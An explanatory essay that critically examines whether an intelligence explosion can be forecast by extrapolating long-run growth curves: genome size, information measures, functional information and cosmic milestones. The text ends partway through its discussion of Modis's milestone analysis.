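# Can an intelligence explosion be extrapolated from the long-run growth of complexity?

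## The extrapolation argument and the curves it depends on

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in machine intelligence, in which AI systems design better AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Some later writers argue that information, complexity and intelligence have grown exponentially or faster from the first cells to modern machines, and that extending this trend predicts an intelligence explosion. Critics answer that the measures are unsound, that physics limits how efficient computation can be, and that the apparent exponentials are the early halves of S-curves, which look exponential at first and then level off.

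Set out in steps, the extrapolation argument runs as follows:

1. Some measure of complexity has grown along a regular curve for a very long time.
2. The curve will continue.
3. The measure tracks intelligence.
4. Therefore intelligence will explode.

Proponents have used very different quantities in the first step, including genome length, the energy that flows through a gram of matter and the computing power that a dollar buys. The argument has the same logical form and can fail in the same places whichever quantity they use.

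### Good's argument and the historical one

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

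Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* sets this passage beside another early source, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection, published in 1958, of a conversation with John von Neumann. They had discussed how the accelerating progress of technology seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Futurists often conflate the two ideas, but Ulam and von Neumann were looking at a trend, whereas Good described a mechanism without citing any trend.

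Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's reasoning assumes the step can repeat, with each AI building a successor that is better than it at building AI. Whether this repetition produces an explosion depends on how much each round adds and on the generation time, which is how long it takes to build an AI that can start work on the next. A curve that begins with bacteria contains no information about either quantity. An irregular history of life would therefore not refute Good's argument, and the extrapolation argument needs its own evidence.

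### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Let A be the measure of complexity and dA/dt the rate at which it changes. Under exponential growth, A rises by a constant percentage per unit of time:

dA/dt = kA, which gives A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

Here A₀ is the starting value and k is the growth rate. The doubling time is constant and equals ln 2 divided by k. With k = 0.0693 per year, a quantity that starts at 1 doubles every ten years, so it reaches 32 after fifty years and 1,024 after a hundred.

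Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with size:

dA/dt = kA^r, with r greater than 1

Suppose r = 2, A starts at 1, and k = 0.01 per year. A grows at 1% a year at first, at 2% a year when it reaches 2, and at 4% a year when it reaches 4, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 50 years, the second 25, and the third 12.5, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 100 years. The solution is A(t) = 1/(1 − t/100), which goes to infinity at year 100. This is the singularity in the mathematical sense. With exponential growth at a constant 1% a year, A would reach only 2.7 by then.

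The date of the singularity is very sensitive to r. If the starting value is 1, the singularity occurs after 1/((r − 1)k) years. With the same k, an exponent of 1.1 puts it 1,000 years away. If r is known only to lie between 1.05 and 1.15, the singularity could be anywhere from 667 to 2,000 years away.

Sandberg, who found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, remarks that few if any writers think it plausible that progress in some domain will become infinite in finite time. The usual reading is that the equation stops describing the world before the date when its value becomes infinite, and that a different process takes over. Some economists have excluded exponents above 1 from their models of knowledge because infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too strict, since a very abstract model can fit well for a time without holding forever.

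Logistic growth is the standard form of the S-curve. It adds a brake to the exponential:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. While A is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The curve rises fastest at its inflection point, where A is half of K, and growth then slows as the bracket approaches zero. With k = 0.0693 and K = 1,000, a quantity that starts near 1 reaches about 31 after fifty years, 506 after a hundred and 970 after a hundred and fifty. Sandberg's illustration is scientific knowledge in a universe with a finite number of useful facts, where each discovery leaves fewer to find. The "singularity" would then be the inflection point, a historically brief passage from a society with almost no technology to one with nearly all possible technology.

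### A steady exponential is not an explosion

The "knee" that people often see in an exponential plotted on ordinary axes, where the curve seems to turn sharply upward, is an artefact of those axes. Shifting the ten-year-doubling curve ten years to the right just halves its height at every point, so an observer in year 20 and an observer in year 200 both see a flat past, a steep future and the same percentage rate of growth.

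This leaves a gap in the argument. If the regular curve in the first step is an exponential, it follows only that the measure will keep growing at the same exponential rate, not that it will explode. The proponent can close the gap by showing that growth has been faster than exponential, or by adding another premise.

Growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. Ord gives the equation dA/dt = A log A, under which A grows doubly exponentially (the exponent itself grows exponentially) and stays finite at every date; the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred an equation of this type. Ord also imagines a measure of intelligence whose monthly growth is 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which outruns every exponential but has no singularity, although many readers would take the rising rates as a sign of one.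 Claiming a singularity at a finite date therefore requires defending a particular equation, not just listing rising growth rates.

The extra premise usually concerns a threshold. Sandberg formalises a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which human intelligence is constant and machine intelligence rises linearly. The machines spend a long time below the human range, where people barely notice their progress, then cross that narrow range and surpass it. The change seems abrupt to humans even though machine progress never accelerates. Good's loop can also serve as a threshold premise if growth is steady until AI systems can do the research, and then the rate jumps. But in that case the argument for an explosion depends on the loop, and the long historical curve provides at most an estimate of when the threshold will be reached.

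Ord stresses that a plain speed-up could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

### What noisy data can show about a ceiling

The second step is that the curve will continue. The logistic objection is that the growth so far may be only the lower part of an S-curve. This is hard to check, because the logistic equation implies that the first signs of a bend are small.

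Write E for the exponential that the logistic curve follows in its earliest stage, carried forward to the present. The logistic value at the same date is

A = E/(1 + E/K)

Now let p = A/K, the fraction of the ceiling that the quantity has reached. Dividing both sides by K and rearranging gives 1/(1 + E/K) = 1 − p, and so

A = (1 − p)E

The true value falls short of the exponential forecast by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached, so the shortfall is 1% at 1% of the ceiling and 10% at 10%. The table uses an exponential that doubles every ten years and a ceiling of 1,000.

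| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Share of ceiling reached, and shortfall from the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 8 | 7.94 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 32 | 31.0 | 3.1% |
| 70 | 128 | 113 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 1,024 | 506 | 50.6% |
| 130 | 8,192 | 891 | 89.1% |

If the data points are uncertain by 10%, the bend is hard to see until the quantity reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. If they are uncertain by a factor of two, as estimates about the remote past can easily be, the curve's shortfall from the early exponential does not exceed the error on a single data point until the inflection point. Having many independent points helps, because their errors partly cancel. But an analyst has to estimate the early growth rate from the same data, and the estimate absorbs part of the bend. An exponential drawn through the year 0 and year 70 values in the table would have a doubling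 time of 10.25 years, where the true early figure is 10. It would look like an excellent fit, because it would miss the logistic curve by less than 6% at every date in between.

The inflection point can also be close. Growth from 1% of the ceiling to the inflection point takes fewer than seven of the initial doubling times. A technology that initially doubles every two years would get there in about 13 years, even though its growth would look perfectly exponential at the start.

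A straight record does provide a little information. An observer who could have detected a 10% shortfall from exponential growth, and finds none, can infer that any logistic ceiling is more than ten times the present level, but cannot tell from the data whether it is 20 times that level or 10^20 times. Even this inference assumes smooth logistic growth; a sudden obstacle would give no warning. Ord reaches a similar conclusion about faster curves, arguing that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way.

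### The appeal to simplicity

Because the data do not settle whether acceleration will continue, those who expect it to continue have appealed to simplicity. They argue that all history to date shows acceleration, so a forecast that it will continue needs no new assumption, while a forecast that it will stop must assume a reversal that the record gives no reason to expect. The post *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies this argument to space travel. It argues that minds running a million times faster than ours would experience interstellar distances as unimaginably larger, so civilisations would turn inward, and that a turn outward would reverse "the general universal trend towards smaller, faster complexity".

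This argument rests on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is preferable. The defenders have a point if simplicity is measured by counting parameters, since an exponential has two, a starting value and a growth rate, while a logistic curve needs a third for the ceiling. But this advantage is slight and easy to overstate. The essay *Occam's Razor* warns that the length of an English sentence is a poor measure of a hypothesis's complexity. "The trend continues" is a very short sentence, but it implies that whatever feeds the growth will never run short, or that a replacement will turn up each time it does.

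The weakness is clearest where people understand what drives a trend. If chips improve because engineers make transistors smaller, and transistors cannot become smaller than atoms, then improvement from shrinking them must eventually stop. Predicting that chips will keep improving after that requires the extra assumption that an unknown technology will take over. Forecasts with and without this assumption fit the growth so far equally well, so the past record does not change their relative odds.

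Levelling off is also a pattern in history. Ord writes that exponential growth is often a good model for the start of a compounding process, which then runs into some limiting factor. A biologist who has watched many populations grow and stall could say that the S-curve is the normal pattern and that endless acceleration would need a special explanation. Defenders reply that when one technology levels off, another takes over, so a chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing rise. That may well be true in particular cases, but it is a claim about mechanisms and needs its own evidence, which an appeal to simplicity can't provide.

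### That a ceiling exists, and that it is near

Anything that uses matter or energy almost certainly has some ceiling on its growth. Sandberg argues that because nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space a civilisation can reach in time t grows at most as t³, which exponential growth eventually exceeds. Physics also limits how much information a region can hold. Sandberg puts this limit at around 10^43 bits for a system of one kilogram and one metre.

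A ten-terabyte disk drive stores just under 10^14 bits, so capacity could double almost a hundred times before reaching that limit. The existence of a ceiling therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion, which could begin, transform the world and end far below it. Ord makes the same point about hyperbolic curves. If A levels off many orders of magnitude above its starting value, the hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still describe an enormous range of capabilities.

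Distant physical limits do not guarantee that growth will continue for long, however. Ord lists several lower ceilings that growth might reach first. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip. Training data may lack the information that some skills require. The process may also stall early because of defects in the AI that started it. A critic of the extrapolation argument therefore has to show that at least one ceiling is close, and a proponent has to show that all of them are far away, but the shape of the curve can't establish either.

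### Why more bits need not mean more intelligence

The third step is the claim that the measure tracks intelligence. Many of the series count information in some form, and both "information" and "complexity" have technical meanings that are easy to confuse with their everyday ones.

Shannon entropy, named after Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, measures how unpredictable a source of symbols is. If symbol i appears with probability p_i, the entropy is

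H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

in bits per symbol. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, the most that two outcomes allow. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because an observer can mostly guess the result.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a single pattern, such as a particular string of digits, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The first million binary digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The shortest program for a random string is therefore usually about as long as the string.

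Suppose we replace every bit of a working chess program, stored as a file of a million bits, with the result of a coin toss. The coin is a source of maximum entropy, and the file's Kolmogorov complexity rises to about a million bits. The original's complexity was lower because its code contained regularities that allowed a shorter program to reproduce it. By both measures the file now contains more information, but it can no longer play chess.

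The mismatch also runs in the other direction. *Complexity and Intelligence*, another LessWrong essay, describes a computer program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth, and prints out the winner of their competition. The winner might be very intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that of the program, since running the program is one way to produce it. A closed system with no true randomness cannot raise its Kolmogorov complexity, however capable the creatures inside it become, while a few million random mutations would raise it at once. So a rising count of bits supports the extrapolation argument only if there is separate evidence that the extra bits are useful.

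Even a measure that follows ability has a scale that people chose. Ord's example is the Elo rating of chess players, which is the logarithm of an underlying strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate, so their progress is linear in Elo and exponential in strength, and it is unclear which description is better. Because a change of scale can turn an exponential into a straight line, there is another reason to be careful with the claim that intelligence has "grown exponentially". Taking the logarithm does not remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows without bound by a certain date, its logarithm does too.

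Any proposal to extend a series into the future therefore raises four questions. What does the series measure? What curve was fitted to it, and would a different curve have fitted as well? What did the curve predict, and for when? What has happened since?

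## Genome size over four billion years

Genome size is the longest biological series that anyone has extrapolated in this way. A genome is an organism's full set of DNA, and biologists measure its length in base pairs, the rungs of the DNA ladder. Sharov (2006), in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, fitted an exponential to the genome sizes of five groups of organisms, from bacteria to mammals, and extended it backwards to date the origin of life. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, added brains, writing and scientific publications to the series, and asked whether the trend was heading for a singularity.

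### Measuring functional genome size

Raw genome length is a poor guide to complexity. Some single-celled organisms carry several orders of magnitude more DNA than a human cell, which biologists call the C-value paradox. Much of the excess consists of duplicates and transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. Sharov therefore used functional genome size, the length of an organism's DNA excluding repeats and sequences without known function. The biologist Chris Adami and colleagues had proposed this measure. Sharov took genome lengths from published sequences and estimated what share of each was functional.

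| Group | Origin (billion years ago) | Basis of the estimate | Functional size (base pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria) | 3.5 | Smallest known prokaryote genomes | 500,000 |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 1.8 to 2.3 | Smallest known eukaryote genome, from a parasite | 2.9 million |
| Worms | 1 | 75% of the genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* | 73 million |
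| Fish | 0.5 | One third of the pufferfish genome | 133 million |
| Mammals | 0.125 | 15% of the mouse, rat and human genomes | 480 million |

The 15% for mammals is a compromise. Natural selection has kept only 5% of the mammalian genome nearly unchanged between species, but some functional DNA may be unique to one species. Transposons that land in functional DNA tend to disappear, so Sharov also looked at long regions without transposons, which make up 12% or 20% of the genome depending on the minimum length. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) cites a later study that found that selection constrains 8.2% of the human genome. Using 8.2% instead of 15% moves the date that Sharov's method gives for the origin of life by only about 0.4 billion years.

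The fitted line was

log₁₀ y = 8.64 + 0.89x

where y is functional genome size in base pairs and x is the date in billions of years, with negative values for the past. Since 10^0.89 is about 7.8, genomes grew 7.8-fold per billion years. The line accounts for 97% of the variation in the logarithms. This sounds more impressive than it is, because a straight line will fit almost any five points that rise fairly steadily. Between neighbouring points in the table, the implied doubling time ranges from about 200 million years (fish to mammals) to about 570 million (prokaryotes to eukaryotes, and again worms to fish). Sharov himself wrote that the data were consistent with exponential growth but did not prove it.

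Sharov and Gordon give the doubling time as 376 million years, but the earlier fit of 7.8-fold growth per billion years implies 338 million. The discrepancy matters little compared with the other uncertainties.

Sharov had reasons to expect exponential growth. A gene that improves the copying of DNA protects every other gene, including later ones. New genes usually begin as duplicates of old ones, so a larger genome provides more raw material, and a body with many cell types has more uses for a new gene. These feedbacks make it plausible that large genomes grow faster than small ones, but they don't imply that the percentage rate stayed the same for ten billion years.

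### The line back to one base pair

The fitted line reaches one base pair, where the logarithm is zero, 9.7 billion years ago. Sharov tested the fit by changing the dates of the two oldest points by up to 300 million years and their genome sizes by a factor of two. The growth rate then ranged from 4.6-fold to 15.3-fold per billion years, and the date at which the line reached one base pair ranged from 7 to 13 billion years ago. Sharov and Gordon report this date as 9.7 ± 2.5 billion years ago. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so they concluded that life began elsewhere and arrived as bacterial spores, a hypothesis known as panspermia.

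The data cover about ten doublings, from 500,000 base pairs to 480 million. Extrapolating back to one base pair adds another nineteen doublings, for which there are no data. The extrapolated date depends entirely on what Sharov called the "strong exponential hypothesis", the assumption that growth was no faster in this earlier period.

The journal printed three reviewers' reports with the 2006 paper, and all three reviewers rejected its argument for panspermia. Adami, whose measure Sharov had used, called it "an example of how not to analyze data". He said that his marathon times also fell along a straight line, but he wouldn't use them to predict when he would break the world record. He also argued that life could not have begun with a few nucleotides, the single units of a DNA strand, and must have started with a jump from nothing to some minimum size. The size of that jump determines the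 estimated date of life's origin. On Sharov's line, a first organism with 1,000 base pairs would date from 6.3 billion years ago, and one with about 43,000 from 4.5 billion, when the Earth formed. Sharov and Gordon reply that even a single nucleotide is too complex to form easily by chance, and that heredity could have begun with simpler self-copying molecules on droplets of oil. This is possible, but the genome data provide no evidence for it.

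Eugene Koonin, another reviewer, objected that the plot combines prokaryotes and eukaryotes in a single trend. For the first 1.5 to 2 billion years all life was prokaryotic, and he knew of no evidence that the largest prokaryote genomes grew in that time or have grown since. He thought it more likely that complexity rose explosively at first, stayed level, and rose again when eukaryotes appeared. Sharov answered that if prokaryotes had always grown more slowly than eukaryotes, the origin of life would lie even further back, but this assumes steady growth before the first data point, which Koonin disputed. Sharov also found it implausible that genomes would grow by five orders of magnitude in a few hundred million years and then by only three in the next 3.5 billion, but growth along an S-curve would also be fast early on and then level off.

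### Record-holders and left walls

The choice of organisms drew the harshest criticism. Pigliucci (2013), in *Moore's law and the origin of life*, called it cherry-picking because adding plants and fungi would disrupt the trend, and he considered this fatal to the whole project. Sharov had left plants out deliberately, both because many plants carry several copies of their genome, which makes the functional part hard to estimate, and because he wanted to follow only the lineages whose genomes had grown fastest. The functional genome of the small flowering plant *Arabidopsis* is about a third the size of a mammal's, although flowering plants and mammals appeared at about the same time.

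Studying records is legitimate, but a record can only rise or stay level. Pigliucci cites the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument that life had to start simple, next to a "left wall" of minimum complexity. Even if lineages then changed at random, some would drift away from the wall and the record would rise, while most life remained bacterial. A rising record is therefore weak evidence that evolution drives organisms in general towards complexity.

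Sharov did not apply the rule consistently either. For the two oldest groups he used the smallest genomes found in living species, reasoning that larger ones had probably evolved later. This was cautious for his purpose, because larger early genomes would flatten the line and push the origin of life further back. But the estimated date depends heavily on the guessed size of those genomes. If the first prokaryotes had 5 million base pairs (the size of the largest genome Sharov cites for archaea, one of the two main groups of prokaryotes), the refitted line would reach one base pair about 13.7 billion years ago, around the time of the Big Bang.

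Pigliucci's other main objection was that extrapolation is safe only if the same mechanism operates beyond the data. His example was a bacterial culture, which grows logistically. If its early growth curve were extended, the culture would soon cover the planet. He made this point against the backward extrapolation, but it applies equally to forward ones.

### Measurement error and an origin on Earth

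Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, accepted Sharov's five points for the sake of argument and looked for errors in the statistics. Ordinary regression assumes that the values on the horizontal axis, here the dates, are exact. Random errors in the dates make the fitted line too flat. A flatter line reaches zero further back in time, so dating errors make life look too old.

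The correction multiplies the fitted slope by

λ = 1 + σ_w²/σ_b²

where σ_w is the typical error in a date and σ_b is the spread of the true dates. Marzban and colleagues put σ_w at about 0.5 billion years and σ_b at 1.36 billion, which gives a λ of about 1.14. The corrected line reaches one base pair around 8.5 billion years ago. Its 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new observation should fall 95% of the time, includes 4.5 billion years. They concluded that the data were compatible with an origin on Earth.

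This result is weaker than it may appear. The corrected line still gives a date long before the Earth existed, and for the line itself to reach 4.5 billion years, λ would have to be about 2.7, which corresponds to typical dating errors of about 1.8 billion years. The interval is also so wide that its lower end at the present day is around 100,000 base pairs, a fifth of the smallest genome in the data. Marzban and colleagues say that no value inside the interval can be called more likely than another, but Yuri Wolf, who reviewed the paper, thought this treatment superficial and wanted a proper comparison of 4.5 with 8.5 billion years. He regarded the paper as a useful tutorial on regression. The paper does show that Sharov's data cannot rule out an origin on Earth. Adami and Koonin give stronger reasons for doubting the early date: nobody knows how large the first genomes were or how fast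 they grew.

Despite criticism of the estimate, *Chemical Elements Abundance in the Universe and the Origin of Life* (2016) repeats the figure of 9.7 billion years and draws the same conclusion about panspermia. Sharov and Gordon also mention another measure of complexity that puts the origin of life only 5 to 6 billion years ago. Panspermia could be tested through Sharov's prediction that bacteria elsewhere in the solar system would share our genetic machinery, but no life has been confirmed there.

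### From genomes to brains, writing and patents

If the trend continues at one doubling every 376 million years, the largest functional genome will be only about 0.0002% longer in a thousand years. Functional genome size also does not track intelligence. Sharov and Gordon acknowledge that it differs little between fish and mammals and not at all between mice and humans. They conclude that above a certain level the genome no longer captures an organism's complexity, because animals store much of the information they need in their minds.

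They therefore continued the series with other quantities. Brain size relative to body size doubled in about 3 million years between chimpanzees and humans. The number of Chinese characters grew from about 2,500 in the oracle-bone script, 3,200 years ago, to about 47,000 today. They described this as a doubling every 825 years, but the figures give about 756. The number of scientific publications doubled every 15 years from 1900 to 1960, and the number of patents doubles about every 25 years. They concluded that the "functional complexity" of civilisation now doubles roughly every 20 years, and attributed the acceleration to new ways of handling information, including language, books, computers and the internet.

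The doubling times of 376 million years and 20 years measure different things over different periods, so the fall from one to the other is weaker evidence of faster-than-exponential growth than it looks.

| Quantity | Period covered | Doubling time | Doublings in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional genome size | 3.5 billion years | 376 million years | about 10 |
| Relative brain size, chimpanzees to humans | about 6 million years | 3 million years | about 2 |
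| Chinese characters | 3,200 years | 825 years | about 4 |
| Scientific publications | 60 years | 15 years | 4 |

Every quantity in the table doubled between two and ten times over the period chosen for it. When the number of doublings stays in such a narrow range, a much shorter period must produce a shorter doubling time. The period shrinks by a factor of about 58 million from the top of the table to the bottom, and the doubling time by about 25 million, so the choice of periods accounts for most of the apparent acceleration. The periods are not entirely arbitrary, because writing and journals appeared late and nothing in the genome could have doubled in 15 years. The table shows that there are now fast-growing things that did not exist before, but not that any single quantity has grown at an increasing rate.

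Putting genomes and culture on one curve would also require knowing how many base pairs of DNA equal one Chinese character or one patent. Sharov and Gordon offer no conversion, and it is hard to see what could provide one. The individual measures are doubtful too. Large dictionaries include characters that few people can read, and English has used 26 letters for centuries with no sign that its speakers' culture stopped developing. Publication counts give a trivial paper the same weight as a major discovery.

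Sharov and Gordon did not predict an intelligence explosion. They argued that forecasts of a singularity rest on measures of single technologies, such as computer speed, that double about every year, whereas civilisation as a whole changes about twenty times more slowly. They expected civilisation's doubling time to stay near 20 years because of shrinking populations, unemployment, environmental damage and the threat of war. They thought machines would not displace people, because people control the resources and machines cannot reproduce themselves.

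The forecast is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. They expect the doubling time to remain stable "as it was stable for billions of years" in the genome, but they have just described it falling by a factor of nearly 20 million. Someone who accepted the combined series could as easily expect it to keep falling. Nobody can check the 20-year figure without an agreed measure of civilisation's complexity. One of their more specific claims now looks wrong. They wrote that computing had become a cheap commodity and that further progress in it would be less revolutionary than in the previous three decades, but the main advances in AI since 2013 have depended on huge increases in computing power.

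### "Information theory and FOOM"

The LessWrong post *Information theory and FOOM* reads the genetic record in the opposite way and does predict an explosion ("FOOM" is slang for a very rapid intelligence explosion). It counts protein domains, the modules that make up proteins, instead of base pairs. Most new genes combine existing domains in a different order. According to the post, about 64% of known domains, and 84% of those found in eukaryotes, evolved before eukaryotes split from prokaryotes some 2 billion years ago. If so, evolution produced most of its information early and then slowed down, while the intelligence of its most intelligent products rose faster and faster.

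The author infers that information yields increasing returns. With 51% of the information in human DNA, one could build a bacterium at best, and with 95 to 99%, a chimpanzee, so the last few per cent are worth far more than the first half. Human science seems to have diminishing returns. The numbers of scientists and journals have doubled every 10 to 15 years, while important discoveries doubled perhaps every 50 to 100 years between 1600 and 1940. If so, people extract only a tiny part of what their data imply, and an AI that used information as efficiently as evolution does could make an enormous number of discoveries from existing knowledge alone.

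The mathematical version assumes that genetic information i grows as the logarithm of time t, and that intelligence grows as e^t. Then t = e^i, so intelligence grows as e^(e^i). The author calls these assumptions irresponsible and says the data need closer study.

The evidence for a slowdown is uncertain. The 64% is the share of single-domain protein families that occur in at least two of three groups: viruses, prokaryotes and eukaryotes. The author treats a shared family as an old one, but commenters pointed out that genes can pass between distant species, so a recent family may also be shared. Families confined to one group are also the least likely to have been discovered. Both problems make domains look older than they are. The post also measured from about 3 billion years ago, which implied that bacteria had gained domains about six times faster before the split than after it. Starting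 3.7 billion years ago, as one commenter suggested, reduces the ratio to about three. The author conceded that this change could remove one of the two exponentials from the formula. In any case, two averages, one before the split and one after, are too few to distinguish a logarithm from any other slowing curve.

Whether the growth of genetic information slowed at all depends on what one counts. By Sharov's measure, genetic information grew exponentially over the same period. The post leaves out regulatory DNA, which controls when and where genes are active, on the grounds that there is much less of it than DNA that codes for proteins. This is wrong for mammals. About 1.5% of the human genome codes for proteins, while about 5% is conserved between species, so most conserved DNA does not code for proteins. Regulatory DNA may account for much of the difference between a mammal and a worm.

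Even if the slowdown is real, it does not follow that each extra bit of information is worth more than the one before. The last line of a computer program may make it run, but only because all the earlier lines are in place, and adding another line need not improve it further. Stored information also does not measure how much searching evolution did. Natural selection tested vast numbers of organisms to find the small changes that led from earlier apes to humans, and almost none of that work remains in the genome as extra length. An AI would have to do its own search. One commenter added that human intelligence appears to depend on hundreds or thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, which looks more like diminishing returns than like a few very valuable bits.

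The formula also has no definite meaning, because its result depends on the unit used to measure i. If i is 1, e^(e^i) is about 15. If one measures the same information in units a tenth the size, i is 10 and the result has more than 9,500 digits.

The comparison between intelligence and knowledge is the argument's weak point, as its author acknowledges. A genome helps to build a brain that then learns from its surroundings, so much of what an intelligent animal knows comes from outside its DNA. An AI reasoning only from existing data has no such source. It can deduce consequences that people have missed, as mathematicians do from axioms, and these may be very valuable, but it cannot deduce facts that the data don't determine. The history of protein domains offers no way to estimate how many useful consequences remain to be found.

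### Functional information and the proposed law

The mineralogist Robert Hazen, the astrobiologist Michael Wong and their colleagues have made a more general claim about the direction of evolution. It uses functional information, a quantity that the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003:

I = −log₂ F

F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a given function at least as well as a chosen level. For example, RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, has four possible units at each position, so there are 4^10, or about a million, different strands ten units long. If 1,024 of them bind tightly enough to a target molecule, F is 1/1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. If only one does, the functional information is 20 bits, the maximum for strands of that length. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) calculates functional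 information for a simulated primitive cell that needed a suitable RNA-like strand from a set of 160. The result was 1.34 bits, which means about 63 of the 160 strands would do.

For the task of playing chess, a working chess program has more functional information than a random file of the same length, because few files of that length can play well. Its Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are not higher than the random file's.

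In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) propose as a law of nature that functional information increases whenever many configurations of a system undergo selection for some function. They intend the law to cover stars and minerals as well as life. Stars build heavier elements from lighter ones, and the Earth's minerals have grown to more than 5,900 known species. In each case, many combinations form and the stable or otherwise successful ones persist.

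This law gives a direction of change but no rate. That matters for the extrapolation argument because logarithmic, linear, exponential and S-shaped growth are all consistent with it. Wong and colleagues say that evolution need not be continuous or permanent. The formation of elements in a star halts when the star explodes, and mineral evolution nearly stops if a planet freezes. In Hazen and Szostak's 2007 computer simulations, functional information sometimes rose in sudden jumps.

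The definition also limits functional information to log₂ N when the number of possible configurations, N, is finite. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) accept that complexity may level off in bounded systems such as atoms and minerals, and suggest that life is perhaps the only known system whose evolution is open-ended. Meredith Root-Bernstein had argued that evolution is not driven towards complexity and that simple organisms remain everywhere. Wong and colleagues replied that simple things can persist while the biosphere as a whole gains functional information.

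That claim is very hard to test. Hazen admits in Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) that nobody can calculate functional information even for a single living cell. The value also depends on the chosen function, so an RNA strand has different values for binding different molecules. Sara Walker, who helped to develop a rival measure of complexity, doubts that any experiment could show whether the law is right. Hazen replies that scientists cannot calculate the exact motion of the asteroid belt either, but understand it well enough to steer spacecraft through it. But astronomers can measure the mass and position of individual asteroids and check their approximations against what happens, while no one has yet made comparable measurements of the functional information in an organism.

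The debate was still open in 2026, when Hazen and Wong published a book on the law, *Time's Second Arrow*. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review, while Publishers Weekly found the proposal "appealing but underwhelming". The review article *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* adopts the law as one of its principles and extends it to the emergence of cognition. Wong and Hazen's summary of the book, *This New Theory Upends 150 Years of Established Science*, claims that the law helps predict the evolution of technology as well as of life and minerals. Hazen has also suggested that open-ended growth has more potential once the parts of a system can reason and run experiments in their heads. This is close to Good's idea of intelligence improving itself, but Hazen gives no growth rate or date.

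## Counting the milestones of cosmic history

Another way to plot all of history on a single curve is to list its major turning points and see how quickly they follow one another. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis did this for the period from the Big Bang to the internet and concluded that change was about to slow. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil used the same turning points to argue that a singularity was near.

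### From thirteen lists to 28 milestones

Modis began with 20 turning points from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice could be biased, so he looked for other people's lists. One was the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Cosmic Calendar*, which maps the history of the universe onto a single year. Others came from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis compiled the thirteenth list himself, partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century.

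The thirteen lists contained 302 dates. Modis sorted them into time bins that get longer further back in time, and chose the bins so that each would hold one cluster of dates. The peak of each cluster gave him the date of a "canonical" milestone. The 28 milestones include the first stars, the first cells with nuclei, the first stone tools and the invention of agriculture. Some of the dates look odd because each is an average over a cluster. For example, the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago belongs to a milestone dated 55 million years ago.

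Modis had no direct measure of complexity, so he inferred it from the spacing of the milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. His reasoning was that an event matters more if it changes more, or if the world stays as the event left it for longer. He then assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, since only the most important events had made the list. If I is this common importance and ΔT the number of years to the next milestone, the complexity that a milestone adds is

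ΔC = I/ΔT

The table applies the formula to the latest milestones, with I set to 1.

| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 0.0011 |
| 24 | Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 539 | 316 | 0.0032 |
| 25 | Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 | 0.0081 |
| 26 | Modern physics, electricity, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 0.020 |
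| 27 | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.022 |
| 28 | Internet, human genome | 5 | not yet known | not yet known |

A milestone's score depends only on how soon the next milestone follows, not on the event itself. Milestone 27 scores twenty times as much as milestone 23 because the next milestone came after 45 years instead of 901. The internet has no score until someone decides what the next milestone is. "Complexity" here means how closely the milestones follow one another.

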